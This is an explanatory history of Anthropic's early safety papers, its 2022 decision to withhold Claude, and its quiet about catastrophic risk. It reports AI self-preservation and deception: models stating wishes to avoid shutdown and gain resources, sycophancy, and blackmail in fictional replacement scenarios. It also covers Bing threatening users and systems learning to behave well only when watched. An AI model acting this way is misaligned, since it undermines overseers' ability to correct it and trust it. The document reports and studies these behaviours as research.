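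The gains were encouraging, but each test had only five participants, and the team left out the best one in each group because they did better alone than the assistant did. More worrying, some participants believed the assistant's confident, false claims even though they knew it was unreliable. They trusted it too much even without any plan on its part to deceive them. When the group's combined answer carried the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, it was still wrong 19 per cent of the time on MMLU and 12 per cent on the stories. Bowman and colleagues concluded that their method wasn't good enough for high-stakes use.

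Anthropic next tried having AI do some of the supervising. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model about ten written principles in place of human judgements of harm. The model answered a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi, then criticised its answer under one of the principles and rewrote it. The team trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced human preferences in a process that otherwise resembled RLHF. Workers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter assistant less harmful than earlier ones at a given level of helpfulness. It was also less evasive and explained its refusals.

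Bai and colleagues began their introduction by writing that they wanted AI to stay helpful, honest and harmless "even as some AI capabilities reach or exceed human-level performance". They thought AI might then be needed to supervise other AI, but that this would only work if the supervising model improved along with the model it supervised and stayed aligned itself. They warned that AI supervision could also hide how decisions were made. They didn't describe what might happen if the supervision failed.

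### Asking models about being shut down

In the same month, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) asked language models about AI risk in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*.

One reason to ask is an old argument that a system pursuing almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, has more resources and stops people from changing the goal. So an AI might resist being switched off even if it didn't hate anyone or have an instinct to survive. Nobody knew whether language models would show any sign of this.

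Writing good test questions by hand is slow, so the team had language models write them. For each trait, such as a wish to avoid being shut down, a model wrote statements that someone with the trait would agree with and others that they would reject. A second model filtered out the poor ones. Human workers checked samples and agreed with 90 to 100 per cent of the labels. The researchers built 154 sets of questions this way, including some on politics, religion and personality, and one group on risks from advanced AI. They then asked models of different sizes, with different amounts of RLHF, which statements they agreed with, and counted how often the answers matched the trait.

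Larger models more often stated a wish to gain resources and to preserve their goals. They were also more likely to tell users what they seemed to want to hear, which the researchers called sycophancy. With more RLHF, models expressed a stronger wish not to be shut down, which was uncomfortable for Anthropic because RLHF was its main method for making models safe. One possible explanation is that people reward an assistant for being helpful, and an assistant that has learned to care about helping may infer that it can't help anyone once it is off. This explanation is fairly innocent, but it matches the old argument, which predicts that the wish to keep running comes from a goal that the AI's makers approve of.

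The experiment showed that certain worrying statements became more common with model size or training, but it can't show that the models wanted anything. It measured only what they said in answer to questions, and they had no means of resisting a shutdown. Language models are trained on text that includes many science fiction stories about computers that resist being shut down, and they may simply be continuing such a story. Their answers can also change with the wording of a question, and questions written by a model may share that model's blind spots.

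That was still useful in 2022, since a developer would want to know about such a trend before models could act on what they stated. Researchers have since tested models that can act, and in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they faced replacement.

### Who could have learned of the worry

The table compares the papers' wording. It leaves out the interpretability paper, which is more about how models work than how they behave.

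| Date | Paper | Problem studied in existing models | Strongest statement about advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Askell and colleagues | Making an assistant helpful, honest and harmless | More powerful systems "might produce truly devastating results" |
| February 2022 | Ganguli and colleagues | Skills and harms that developers can't forecast | Ever-larger models may have an unpredictable "harmful societal impact" |
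| April 2022 | Bai and colleagues, on human feedback | Training an assistant with people's preferences | "potential safety failures from advanced AI systems" |
| September 2022 | *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | Provoking harmful answers | None in the abstract |
| November 2022 | Bowman and colleagues | Supervising a model that knows more than its user | Models may be "acting intentionally to mislead us" |
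| December 2022 | Bai and colleagues, on Constitutional AI | Training against harm without human labels for it | AI may "reach or exceed human-level performance" |
| December 2022 | Perez and colleagues | Traits that models claim to have | Larger models state more wishes for resources and for keeping their goals |

By the end of 2022, Anthropic's researchers were writing more plainly about how things might go wrong. They said that a model could know more than its supervisors, deceive them or prefer not to be switched off. They were no plainer about the consequences. The strongest word in the table is still "devastating", from the first paper, and no entry mentions extinction or humanity losing control.

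The change is easier to see in the abstracts, which are all that many people read. None of the table's four abstracts from before November 2022 mentions systems that outperform people. Bowman and colleagues opened their November abstract with the problem of supervising such systems, and Perez and colleagues included the finding about shutdown in their December abstract. A reporter skimming Anthropic's new papers would have been much more likely to notice the worry at the end of 2022 than at the beginning.

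Alignment researchers could have noticed Anthropic's concern about AI risk from the start. They would have understood "handleable" at once, and could have followed the citations to earlier writing on superintelligence and on machines that resist correction. Policymakers would have found it harder to notice, because Anthropic wrote only one of these papers with them in mind, and it mostly described social dangers they already knew about. A congressional aide who read that paper before Clark testified that September would have learned that AI could develop harmful skills without warning, which is more than Clark told the senators, but not that his co-founders feared a system nobody could stop.

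Scientific habit probably explains much of the restraint. Researchers are supposed to claim only what their experiments support, and nobody could run an experiment on a superhuman AI. The founders also preferred testable faults to speculation, as Dario Amodei had explained on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. But these reasons apply only to papers, and Anthropic was free to write what it liked in a funding announcement. By then it had already published the word "devastating" under six founders' names, so it was evidently willing to put the worry on record, at least where few people outside the field would see it.

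## The Claude model trained in 2022 and not released

Anthropic's papers described its experimental assistants in detail, but readers couldn't try them. In the summer of 2022 the company finished a much better one and named it Claude. Perrigo reported that Dario Amodei had never seen such a powerful chatbot and that the team that built it was in awe. Anthropic had about 50 employees and no product, and Amodei knew that a launch could make the company rich and famous. He chose to keep testing Claude internally. About three months later, on 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic didn't release Claude to the public until March 2023.

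This episode matters a lot for judging Anthropic's motives, because the company had a working chatbot and chose not to release it. But Anthropic isn't known to have explained the choice publicly at the time. Its accounts all date from after ChatGPT's success, when the value of a good chatbot was obvious.

### How Anthropic has explained the decision

Anthropic first explained why it had not released the model in *Core views on AI safety*, a statement of its beliefs published on 8 March 2023. It said that the first version of Claude dated from spring 2022 and that it had chosen to prioritize safety research with the model over a public release. According to the statement, Anthropic had since begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

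Safety research alone is an odd reason not to release a model, since a company can study a model and sell it at the same time, as Anthropic has done ever since. Just before giving that reason, Anthropic gave a better one. It kept most of its capabilities research private to avoid speeding up AI progress, and tried to be careful about demonstrating what the newest models could do. That also explains the remark about the gap, since rivals learn much less about what they could build from a chatbot slightly ahead of the public ones than from one far ahead.

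In the same post, Anthropic warned that rapid progress might set off races in which companies or countries deploy AI they can't trust, but it did not connect that fear to Claude. Perrigo made the connection in 2024, after interviewing Amodei, and wrote that Amodei had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei said he suspected he had done the right thing, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

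Ben Mann, who was at Anthropic from the start, recalled in 2025 that friends could use a version of Claude through Slack, a workplace messaging service. He too said that the company had been afraid of accelerating AI.

Amodei was blunter in February 2026, on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast. NDTV quoted him saying "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called the decision not to release the model "very commercially expensive" and thought Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI as a result, though the world had probably "gained a few months". The rivalry with OpenAI was in the news at the time, and Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) mentions that Amodei and Sam Altman had just failed to join hands for a group photograph at a summit in New Delhi.

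The dates in these accounts are roughly compatible, since Anthropic could have had a first version in spring and, after further training, a finished chatbot in summer. All four accounts also include a worry about speeding up AI among the reasons for not releasing it, which fits the company's early plan to keep the core technical details of its models private.

Anthropic did not mention a commercial cost in 2023. Perrigo estimated in 2024 that the decision not to release the model had probably cost billions of dollars, and by 2026 Amodei was talking about the expense himself. In the summer of 2022 he knew he was giving something up, but he can't have known how much. ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application in history, but even the people who built it had thought it was a risky bet.

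Anthropic also benefits from the story. Perrigo wrote that many people in AI safety took the decision as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money and acclaim, and that they found Amodei more credible than other executives who gave similar warnings. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, praised the delay in a paper she co-wrote in 2023 as a way to avoid the rush and carelessness that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. This doesn't make the story false, and part of it has independent support, because people at OpenAI heard in November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. But the only evidence for the motive is the word of Anthropic and its founders.

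### Rumours of Claude and the release of ChatGPT

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel first reported the link between the two chatbots in The Atlantic in November 2023. OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 when its leaders heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. They told employees to launch one of their own within weeks, using an older model.

Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens with the claim that the generative AI boom might have come later without the rivalry between the two companies. The full report, which Inside Retail republished, draws on four people familiar with the events. Some OpenAI employees were already working on a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was building a chat interface. Its managers had considered launching the assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. When Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project in mid-November, he told staff to get a chatbot ready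 as fast as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later.

These reports agree, but both rely on anonymous sources, some of whom may be the same people. An article for ChatGPT's third anniversary, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, similarly reports that some employees feared OpenAI was rushing out an unfinished product, and that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market. The excerpt doesn't name the competitor, so it is stronger evidence that OpenAI rushed than that Anthropic was the reason.

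OpenAI was close to having a chatbot without any help from Anthropic. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* presents passages from the evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One passage, from an unpublished book by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and a co-author, describes a dinner at Bill Gates's house on 24 August 2022 where Altman demonstrated a forthcoming ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. Nadella and his co-author were working on the book in 2023, so they may have used the name ChatGPT with hindsight. Still, Altman was showing Microsoft a chatbot at about the time Amodei decided to keep his private.

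OpenAI was worried about other rivals. In text messages from 2022, Mira Murati, its technology chief, objected to getting something out in a couple of weeks "at any cost" because of a rumour that Stability AI, an open-source developer, was releasing a similar model. OpenAI was also negotiating a $10 billion investment from Microsoft, and Musk's lawyers claimed that Microsoft wanted it to generate $100 million in revenue first. OpenAI plainly had more than one reason to hurry, although the lawyers had an interest in making it look greedy and ChatGPT was free when it launched.

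Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and former board members described ChatGPT's launch under oath. Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released it without telling them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported from the courtroom in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed.

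A two-week scramble, Altman's general habits, or OpenAI's view of ChatGPT as a modest research preview could each explain why nobody told the board. In the reported testimony, neither witness gave Anthropic as the reason for the launch, so the claim that Anthropic prompted it still depends on what anonymous sources told journalists.

Before any of this reporting, and soon after Anthropic published its explanation in 2023, a commenter on a forum about AI risk guessed that someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, and that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely as a result. The commenter put the probability at only about 30 per cent. The later reporting supports the weaker claim that the rumour affected when OpenAI launched a chatbot and which model it used. Nobody has reported how the rumour started. Friends with access through Slack could have mentioned Claude to someone at OpenAI,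 but there is no evidence that they did.

### Whether withholding Claude slowed anything

Suppose that a race begins when the first really impressive chatbot reaches the public. Its starting date is then the earlier of two dates:

start of the race = min(Anthropic's launch, OpenAI's launch)

Anthropic could delay its own launch but not OpenAI's, so by waiting it could gain at most the time between the day it might have launched and the day OpenAI did. If rumours of Claude made OpenAI launch sooner, then training Claude brought OpenAI's launch forward even though Anthropic never released the model.

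The reported dates allow a rough estimate. Only the middle row of this table happened.

| What Anthropic does | First launch | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Never trains Claude | OpenAI, mid-March 2023 | About three and a half months later |
| Trains Claude and withholds it | OpenAI, 30 November 2022 | No difference |
| Releases Claude at the end of summer | Anthropic, about 1 September 2022 | About three months earlier |

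On these figures, Amodei is about right that withholding Claude gained the world a few months compared with releasing it, but the world still lost a few months compared with Anthropic never building it. Anthropic would answer that it needed large models for its safety research and that someone else would have built a chatbot anyway. Both are reasonable arguments for building Claude, but they don't show that withholding it slowed the industry overall.

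The estimate could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI had only considered a March launch, and might have moved it because of Stability AI or any other competitor. Releasing Claude might also have caused much less excitement than ChatGPT did. Meta had released its own chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT, and few people cared. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023) reports that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called BlenderBot boring "because it was made safe". Anthropic had also trained its assistants to avoid harm, and a small company's chatbot might have had the same reception, in which case there was no race for Anthropic to delay by withholding it.

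But Amodei's fear of a race was well founded. ChatGPT had more than a million users within five days of its release. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by January 2023, employees at Google and Meta were describing pressure to move faster that might override safety concerns.

Anthropic's restraint could also have only a limited effect while other companies had strong models. OpenAI showed GPT-4 to its board in the summer of 2022, according to Toner's deposition, and did not release it until March 2023. So for several months, both companies had systems well ahead of anything the public could use. Amodei made a similar point in 2026, when he said that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were.

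Delaying Claude's release was useful only if someone used the extra time. Anthropic's researchers could keep testing Claude, though it isn't clear how much of the safety work they published that winter depended on it. Politicians and the public couldn't use the time because they didn't know about the delay. Perrigo wrote that ChatGPT alerted regulators to the danger that Amodei had worried about for years. If so, releasing Claude earlier might have started public discussion of that danger sooner, but it might also have started the race sooner. Anthropic could have tried to start the discussion without releasing anything, by warning people about the systems that were coming, but it gave no such warning in its announcements, its letters or Clark's testimony that year.

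### The prisoner's dilemma

Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma when he spoke to Perrigo. In this game theory thought experiment, two prisoners each choose to betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Amodei saw the same problem in AI, where the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that behave responsibly.

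The table applies this to Anthropic and OpenAI, each of which has an unreleased chatbot. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. Each pair lists Anthropic's result first, then OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI withholds | OpenAI releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic withholds** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Anthropic releases** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If OpenAI withholds, Anthropic gets 5 by releasing and 3 by withholding. If OpenAI releases, Anthropic gets 1 by releasing and 0 by withholding. Releasing is better for Anthropic either way, and OpenAI faces the same choice. So both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had withheld. In November 2022, OpenAI had released and Anthropic had not. Anthropic released Claude the following March, which put both companies in the outcome where each gets 1.

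With the payoffs in this table, Anthropic would have done better by releasing Claude whatever OpenAI did. Amodei withheld it, so perhaps he valued avoiding a race more than the table assumes. If Anthropic gets 6 instead of 3 when both companies withhold, it prefers to withhold if OpenAI does and to release if OpenAI does, so it has to guess what OpenAI will do. If p is the probability that OpenAI withholds, withholding is worth 6p to Anthropic on average, and releasing is worth 5p + 1 × (1 − p), or 4p + 1. Withholding is therefore better when p is above one half. With these invented numbers, Anthropic should have withheld Claude only if it thought OpenAI would probably withhold its chatbot too. Altman was already demonstrating that chatbot to Microsoft, so expecting OpenAI to withhold it would have been optimistic.

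People often get out of a prisoner's dilemma by playing it repeatedly, because each player can reward the other's restraint and punish a betrayal in the next round. This works only if they can see what the other player did. For most of 2022, OpenAI could see that Anthropic had not released a chatbot, but not whether it had one to release, so OpenAI could not reciprocate Anthropic's restraint.

The rumour made this worse. OpenAI's leaders apparently learned that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, but there is no sign that they learned of its decision to wait, which Anthropic kept secret. They may reasonably have expected a launch soon. In the table, a player who expects the other to release should release too, and that's roughly what Altman did.

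A good reply to this criticism is that Anthropic could not have advertised its restraint without revealing that it had a model worth holding back, and that news alone might have set off the race. Rivals who know that something is possible can work towards it with more confidence, even if they don't know how anyone did it. They would have learned far more from a release, which would also have given investors and the public a product to be excited about. A commenter on the same forum ranked the options by how much they speed up AI, from least to most: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, demonstrating it in public, and releasing it. Anthropic aimed for secrecy but competitors heard about its model, which was still better than releasing it.

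Withholding Claude could also be worthwhile even if no other company held back. If a launch would start a race, a company that doesn't launch avoids starting it, and any delay before a rival launches is a gain. This seems closer than the prisoner's dilemma to what Amodei described in 2026. He said that Anthropic waited until someone else had started the arms race and then felt free to release its own model, but he didn't claim to have expected OpenAI to cooperate.

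Anthropic might have tried something between secrecy and an announcement. It could have told OpenAI privately that it would wait if OpenAI did, but its founders had recently left that company, and neither side could have enforced a promise. Or it could have published general rules for when it would release a model, without saying how good its current one was. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic said it planned to commit, in ways outsiders could check, to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards. Rivals can see and copy commitments like these, but they had none from Anthropic to copy in 2022.

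### GPT-2, a model withheld with a public warning

Several of Anthropic's founders had already seen a company withhold a model and publicly explain why. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It warned that people could use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and produce spam automatically. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the announcement.

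After the warning, newspapers wrote widely about an AI that was too dangerous to release, and many researchers accused OpenAI of hype. Some complained that outsiders couldn't check its claims without the model. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months while it looked for misuse. It found no strong evidence of any and published the full model that November. By then two young researchers had published their own copy.

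The founders might well have concluded that a dramatic warning makes people curious about a model and suspicious of the company that built it. This is a guess about their thinking in 2022, since they have given other reasons for the Claude decision. The two cases also involved different dangers. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake articles and spam, and a public warning could help others prepare. Anthropic worried about how rivals would react to Claude, and a warning might have provoked that reaction.

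OpenAI's openness let critics dispute its reasons while it was still withholding the full model, and judge after the release whether the fears had been exaggerated. Nobody outside Anthropic could do either with Claude in 2022. By the time Anthropic explained its decision to hold Claude back, ChatGPT had been out for more than three months, and it was too late for any argument to change that decision.

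In April 2026, Anthropic handled another powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, much more the way OpenAI had handled GPT-2. It announced the model, warned that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations.

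## The case that the quiet was deliberate caution

Anthropic's founders gave most of their reasons for the company's low profile after ChatGPT's release. The main exception is the Amodeis' interview with the Future of Life Institute, published on 4 March 2022. Anthropic hadn't finished the first Claude by then, so they couldn't have been making excuses for a past decision not to release it. That makes the interview better evidence of their motives than anything they have said since, though they may still have described those motives too favorably.

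Their reasons fall into three groups: avoiding a race, waiting for evidence before making claims, and protecting Dario Amodei's judgement from the influence of an audience. None of them explains all of the quiet.

### Avoiding a race

Lucas Perry, who hosted the Future of Life Institute interview, asked how Anthropic saw its place in the race towards artificial general intelligence. Dario Amodei described a balance in which Anthropic should build large models because it needed them for its safety research, but shouldn't race ahead or try to build models far bigger than other companies'. He also said it shouldn't try to "ramp up excitement or hype about giant models or the latest advances". He wanted to work on models reasonably close to the state of the art and to set an example that other developers might follow.

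Hype can speed up a race between AI developers even if it reveals no technical secrets. An impressive demonstration persuades investors to fund large models. More developers can then build them, so each faces more rivals and has less time for testing. In August 2023 Amodei described part of this process to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. He thought money was driving most of the acceleration in AI because people could see how much economic value it had, and he expected spending on the largest models to rise about a hundredfold. He also said that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" of the previous winter.

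The same worry led Anthropic to generally not publish capabilities research, a policy it described in an essay of 8 March 2023. Anthropic used the term for work that makes AI better at tasks in general, such as a more efficient language model or a better reinforcement learning algorithm. It did publish methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless, and research into whether those methods work.

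The policy is hard to apply because methods for aligning models, such as RLHF, can also make them more useful. Anthropic admitted that such methods are often economically valuable. In April 2022 its researchers published a detailed account of using RLHF to train a helpful assistant, about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI already knew the method well, so the paper probably didn't help it much. But a company that cared only about slowing its rivals would not have published it.

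Anthropic was much more open about interpretability. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that it released about 15 hours of video lectures with one early paper, along with some of the software its team had used. Dario Amodei explained that few other organisations were trying to reverse-engineer language models in this way, and that it would be bad if the work depended on one team for long. This openness is fairly good evidence that the quiet was deliberate, because if Anthropic had just neglected publicity, it would probably have neglected it for interpretability too.

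Ordinary business sense would lead a company to share and withhold much the same things as caution would. Amodei told Patel about "compute multipliers", improvements in a model's design that have the same effect as more computing power. Anthropic shared each one only with the staff who needed to know about it. Any AI company would want to keep such things from its competitors, whatever it thought about AI races. The policy on capabilities research is therefore weak evidence of motive. The decision not to release Claude in 2022 is better evidence, because holding back a product can lose sales, while keeping a training method secret does not.

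Amodei's secrecy seems to predate Anthropic, which is better evidence that it had little to do with the company's business. In about 2017 he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute", which argued that a few ingredients matter most in building intelligent systems, chiefly computing power, the amount and quality of data, and a suitable training objective. He told Patel that he showed it to only a few people, and other documents to almost nobody. He was partly inspired by Leo Szilard, a physicist who kept his early discoveries about nuclear weapons secret and gave some of his patents to the British Admiralty. Amodei added that it was easy to be self-aggrandising about such comparisons, and that he and his colleagues might just be "Silicon Valley people building technology". This account is his own recollection from 2023.

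Anthropic's staff described similar worries in early 2023, before the company published its essay. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* is a forum post by someone who was considering joining Anthropic's operations team and had talked to people inside and outside the company. Staff said anyone could question whether releasing a system or publishing a paper might do harm. The team had sometimes put off a decision until it had dealt with such doubts, though the writer couldn't tell whether the doubts changed the decision or only delayed it. The writer also mentioned a concern that new AI companies draw attention to the economic value of advanced models and add to investors' excitement.

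In a forum discussion of the March essay, *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a commenter reported a conversation with another employee. The employee said Anthropic wanted to be near the front in capabilities to keep its research relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up a race. These accounts are second-hand, and people who work at a company tend to believe in its strategy. Still, the accounts match what Amodei had said in public a year earlier.

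Daniela Amodei came even closer to describing the Claude decision in advance. While explaining public benefit corporations to the Future of Life Institute, she imagined that Anthropic had built a language model it thought was unsafe. Shareholders might want to sell it, but the law would protect the company if it said it wanted to do more safety research first. A few months later, Anthropic had a model it could have sold and kept it for safety research. But her example was about a model producing harmful answers, and she didn't mention what rivals would do if they saw it.

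### Whether a warning is also an advertisement

Avoiding hype is a good explanation for Anthropic's quiet about capabilities, and for some of its quiet about itself, since a start-up that gives few interviews creates less excitement. It is a much worse explanation for the quiet about risk, because telling people that a technology might kill them doesn't seem like a way to promote it.

Holden Karnofsky argued in January 2023, in Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, that warning people about AI can backfire. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, so he isn't a detached observer. He imagined someone trying to persuade a friend to worry about AI. They have to start by convincing the friend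 that AI could be extremely powerful, because otherwise the friend won't care about the danger. But the power is easier to understand than the danger, so the friend accepts the first point before taking in the second and tries to make sure that people or countries they like build powerful AI first.

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky wrote that this had happened in several significant cases, but he said he shouldn't give examples, so readers can't check them. He worried most about governments, particularly national security officials, because he thought they cared more about staying ahead of other countries than about dangers that threaten every country. More generally, he thought people who hear "dangerous" tend to infer "powerful and important".

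Amodei had seen something similar happen with GPT-2, which he helped OpenAI announce in 2019. When Patel suggested it was laughable to think GPT-2 could have done any harm, Amodei replied that OpenAI had called its release decision an experiment and admitted it might not be necessary. He and his colleagues had wanted to establish a habit of thinking carefully before releasing models. But people also judged whether the organisation had a reputation for hype or credibility. He wondered whether he could get across any message more complicated than "this thing right here is dangerous".

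A wish to avoid hype could plausibly have led Anthropic to stay quiet about risk, but none of the founders is known to have given this reason in 2021 or 2022. In March 2022 Amodei objected to hype about big models and new advances, not to warnings about risk.

Karnofsky's argument doesn't really support silence either. He recognized that one could argue that raising awareness of AI's dangers had done more harm than good by attracting investment, but he disagreed. In Cold Takes, he asked people to explain the danger in as much detail as they could, especially how an AI could end up acting against its builders. Explaining that danger gives nobody a reason to build such an AI first. Anthropic was well placed to explain this, with a former technology journalist among its founders and several people who had thought about the subject for years.

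Jack Clark's testimony to the Senate in September 2022 fits poorly with this explanation. He told senators that China was roughly level with the United States in AI and asked for more public computing power, but he didn't mention the possibility of catastrophe. If Karnofsky is right about how governments react, this was close to the worst combination, because the senators heard a reason to hurry and very little about why hurrying might be dangerous. Clark was answering questions about American competitiveness, which excuses a lot. But it's hard to believe that Anthropic was keeping quiet about risk to avoid a race when its co-founder was willing to talk to Congress about that race.

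### Waiting for evidence

The more direct reason the founders gave for saying little about catastrophe was that they couldn't yet show much. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Dario Amodei questioned "how much value there is in talking about that a lot today" because he thought existential risk was hard to work on, and that discussion with no basis in experiments could drift in an unproductive direction.

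He also believed that experiments had recently become possible, because some models now had a few of the properties that people feared in future systems. He said this might not have been true five years earlier. The models would respond to anything, and in narrow ways they already knew more than people did. His example was cricket, about which he knew nothing. A developer could train a model and let hundreds of people use it for days before anyone asked it about cricket, and until then nobody would know what it would say. Its responses on harmful subjects, such as neo-Nazi views, could go unnoticed in the same way.

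Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic's scientists tested a model for danger by asking it how to take over the world, as if in the board game Risk, to see if it came up with a grand plan. Hired testers, she said, were more likely to ask how to kill a neighbour's dog. So Anthropic was already looking for signs of the larger danger, but had very little to report.

Amodei's remark isn't quite a policy on publicity, because "talking about that a lot" could mean talking among researchers as well as to the public. Daniela Amodei came closer to describing one later, when Perry asked whether Anthropic had a plan for communicating its ideas about safe AI to researchers and policymakers. She told the Future of Life Institute that the company published papers for other researchers and had a policy team of "like 1.5 people" to turn technical results into something officials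 could use. The company was also helping the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency, develop a framework for managing AI risk.

Her brother, Dario Amodei, added that laws work best when they formalize what developers have already found to be good practice, and that someone writing a law about a technology that doesn't exist yet may not know what words to use. Neither of them mentioned newspapers or the public, but Perry hadn't asked about those. When Perry asked at the end of the Future of Life Institute interview where people could follow their work, Dario said Anthropic was "relatively low key" and wanted to concentrate on research without distractions and be judged by its results.

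A year later Anthropic expressed the same idea when it wrote that its motto had been "show, don't tell". The Amodeis had described the practice while it was still going on, so Anthropic clearly didn't invent it afterward to explain away two quiet years. Without that earlier account, it would be reasonable to suspect the motto, because Anthropic revealed it just as the company stopped following it.

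This preference for evidence fits the papers, where researchers wrote about deception and shutdown once they had experiments on related problems. It also explains some of the quiet about the company, because founders who want readers to judge results have less reason to give interviews about themselves. It fits Amodei's distaste for general predictions, too. He told the Future of Life Institute that blind pessimism and blind optimism were the two least useful attitudes to the future, because the first is meant to frighten people and the second to make them complacent.

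However, waiting for evidence is risky if the danger stays hidden, because proof may come too late to warn anyone. Anthropic promised to "sound the alarm" if safety techniques turned out to be unable to prevent disaster, and said it would need large models to gather convincing evidence of this. It also admitted that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed, and that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky described how this could happen. Early systems misbehave and people become worried. Developers train the bad behaviour away and the worry fades, but the systems have actually learned to behave well when someone might catch them.

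It is also unclear how much evidence Amodei himself needed. In August 2023 he told Patel that two facts were enough to make him "really worried", without any detailed theory of how AI develops dangerous goals:

- Developers are getting closer to powerful models that act on their own, and at some point nobody will be able to stop one that wants to destroy humanity.
- Developers are bad at controlling the models they have, and can end up with something very different from what they intended.

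He could have said both of these things in 2022, and nearly did. In the Future of Life Institute interview he described the fear of powerful systems that nobody can stop, and said that today's models were unpredictable and hard to control. He gained a better example in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users, which he called the best illustration so far of the second fact. An example like that makes a warning more persuasive, but he had already believed the argument was at least plausible.

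The wait for evidence is therefore a good reason for Anthropic to have avoided confident claims about catastrophe, but it doesn't explain why the company never mentioned the subject in its announcements. Amodei told a podcast audience that the argument sounded plausible, that the stakes were high and that he didn't know if it was right. Anthropic could have said the same in a paragraph of a funding announcement without running any experiments.

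### Protecting judgement

Near the end of their interview, Patel asked Amodei why he was less public than the heads of other AI companies, since he didn't post on Twitter and did few podcasts. Amodei said he was proud of this, and that it suited him if people thought he was boring. He had watched people he worked with come to depend on a crowd's approval, and thought it could "destroy your mind". His example was people who had become known on Twitter for doubting deep learning, the method behind modern AI, which uses large neural networks. It seemed to him that some of them had changed their minds but couldn't drop the doubt their followers knew them for.

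He also disliked people treating a company as an extension of its chief executive, and wanted them to think more about "the nameless, bureaucratic institution and its incentives" than about him. He told Patel that everyone wants a friendly face but that friendly faces can be misleading.

This sounds sincere, and it is a good reason for a chief executive to avoid publicity. But he gave it in August 2023, the week after he testified to the Senate about AI and biological weapons, when Anthropic was no longer quiet. It also applies only to him, since the six other founders could have given interviews without endangering his independence of mind. The most similar reason he gave during the quiet years was that Anthropic didn't want to be distracted from research, which is a different concern.

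His second point is an argument for a more open company. If people should judge Anthropic by its structure and incentives, they need to know what those are. In early 2023 a commenter on *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* had searched for information about the company's board and found none. Another praised safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for answering difficult questions about their views, and OpenAI for publishing its alignment plan. This commenter was surprised that Anthropic had engaged least of the three. If people who followed AI safety closely couldn't find out how Anthropic worked, the general public was even less likely to.

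Amodei's worry about crowds could also explain the quiet about risk, though this extends his argument. Someone famous for predicting catastrophe may find it as hard to change their mind as someone famous for doubting deep learning. Amodei was very unsure what form a catastrophe would take, and told Patel that if everything went wrong, it might happen in a way nobody had anticipated. A person that uncertain has good reason not to make a career of predicting catastrophe. But Amodei made the argument only about himself and the approval of other people, and he isn't known to have offered it as a reason for Anthropic to say less about danger.

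### Whether the founders owed the public a warning

Even if all three reasons are sincere, there is a moral objection to the quiet. The founders had built GPT-3 and studied how such models improve, so they knew more than almost anyone about where the technology was going. They thought it might cause a catastrophe. Most of the people it would harm had no say in whether anyone built it, and Anthropic was building it too. People in that position seem to owe everyone else an early warning, so that voters and governments have time to decide what to do.

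Daniela Amodei herself gave a good reason for urgency. At the payments company Stripe, she had seen every day how many rules financial businesses must follow, and she told the Future of Life Institute that it "kind of blows my mind" that AI was still largely unregulated. Even a developer that wanted to behave responsibly had no clear guidelines. She hoped for industry standards in the next few years and thought governments and independent groups would have to help. But governments are slow to regulate a danger that few voters have heard of.

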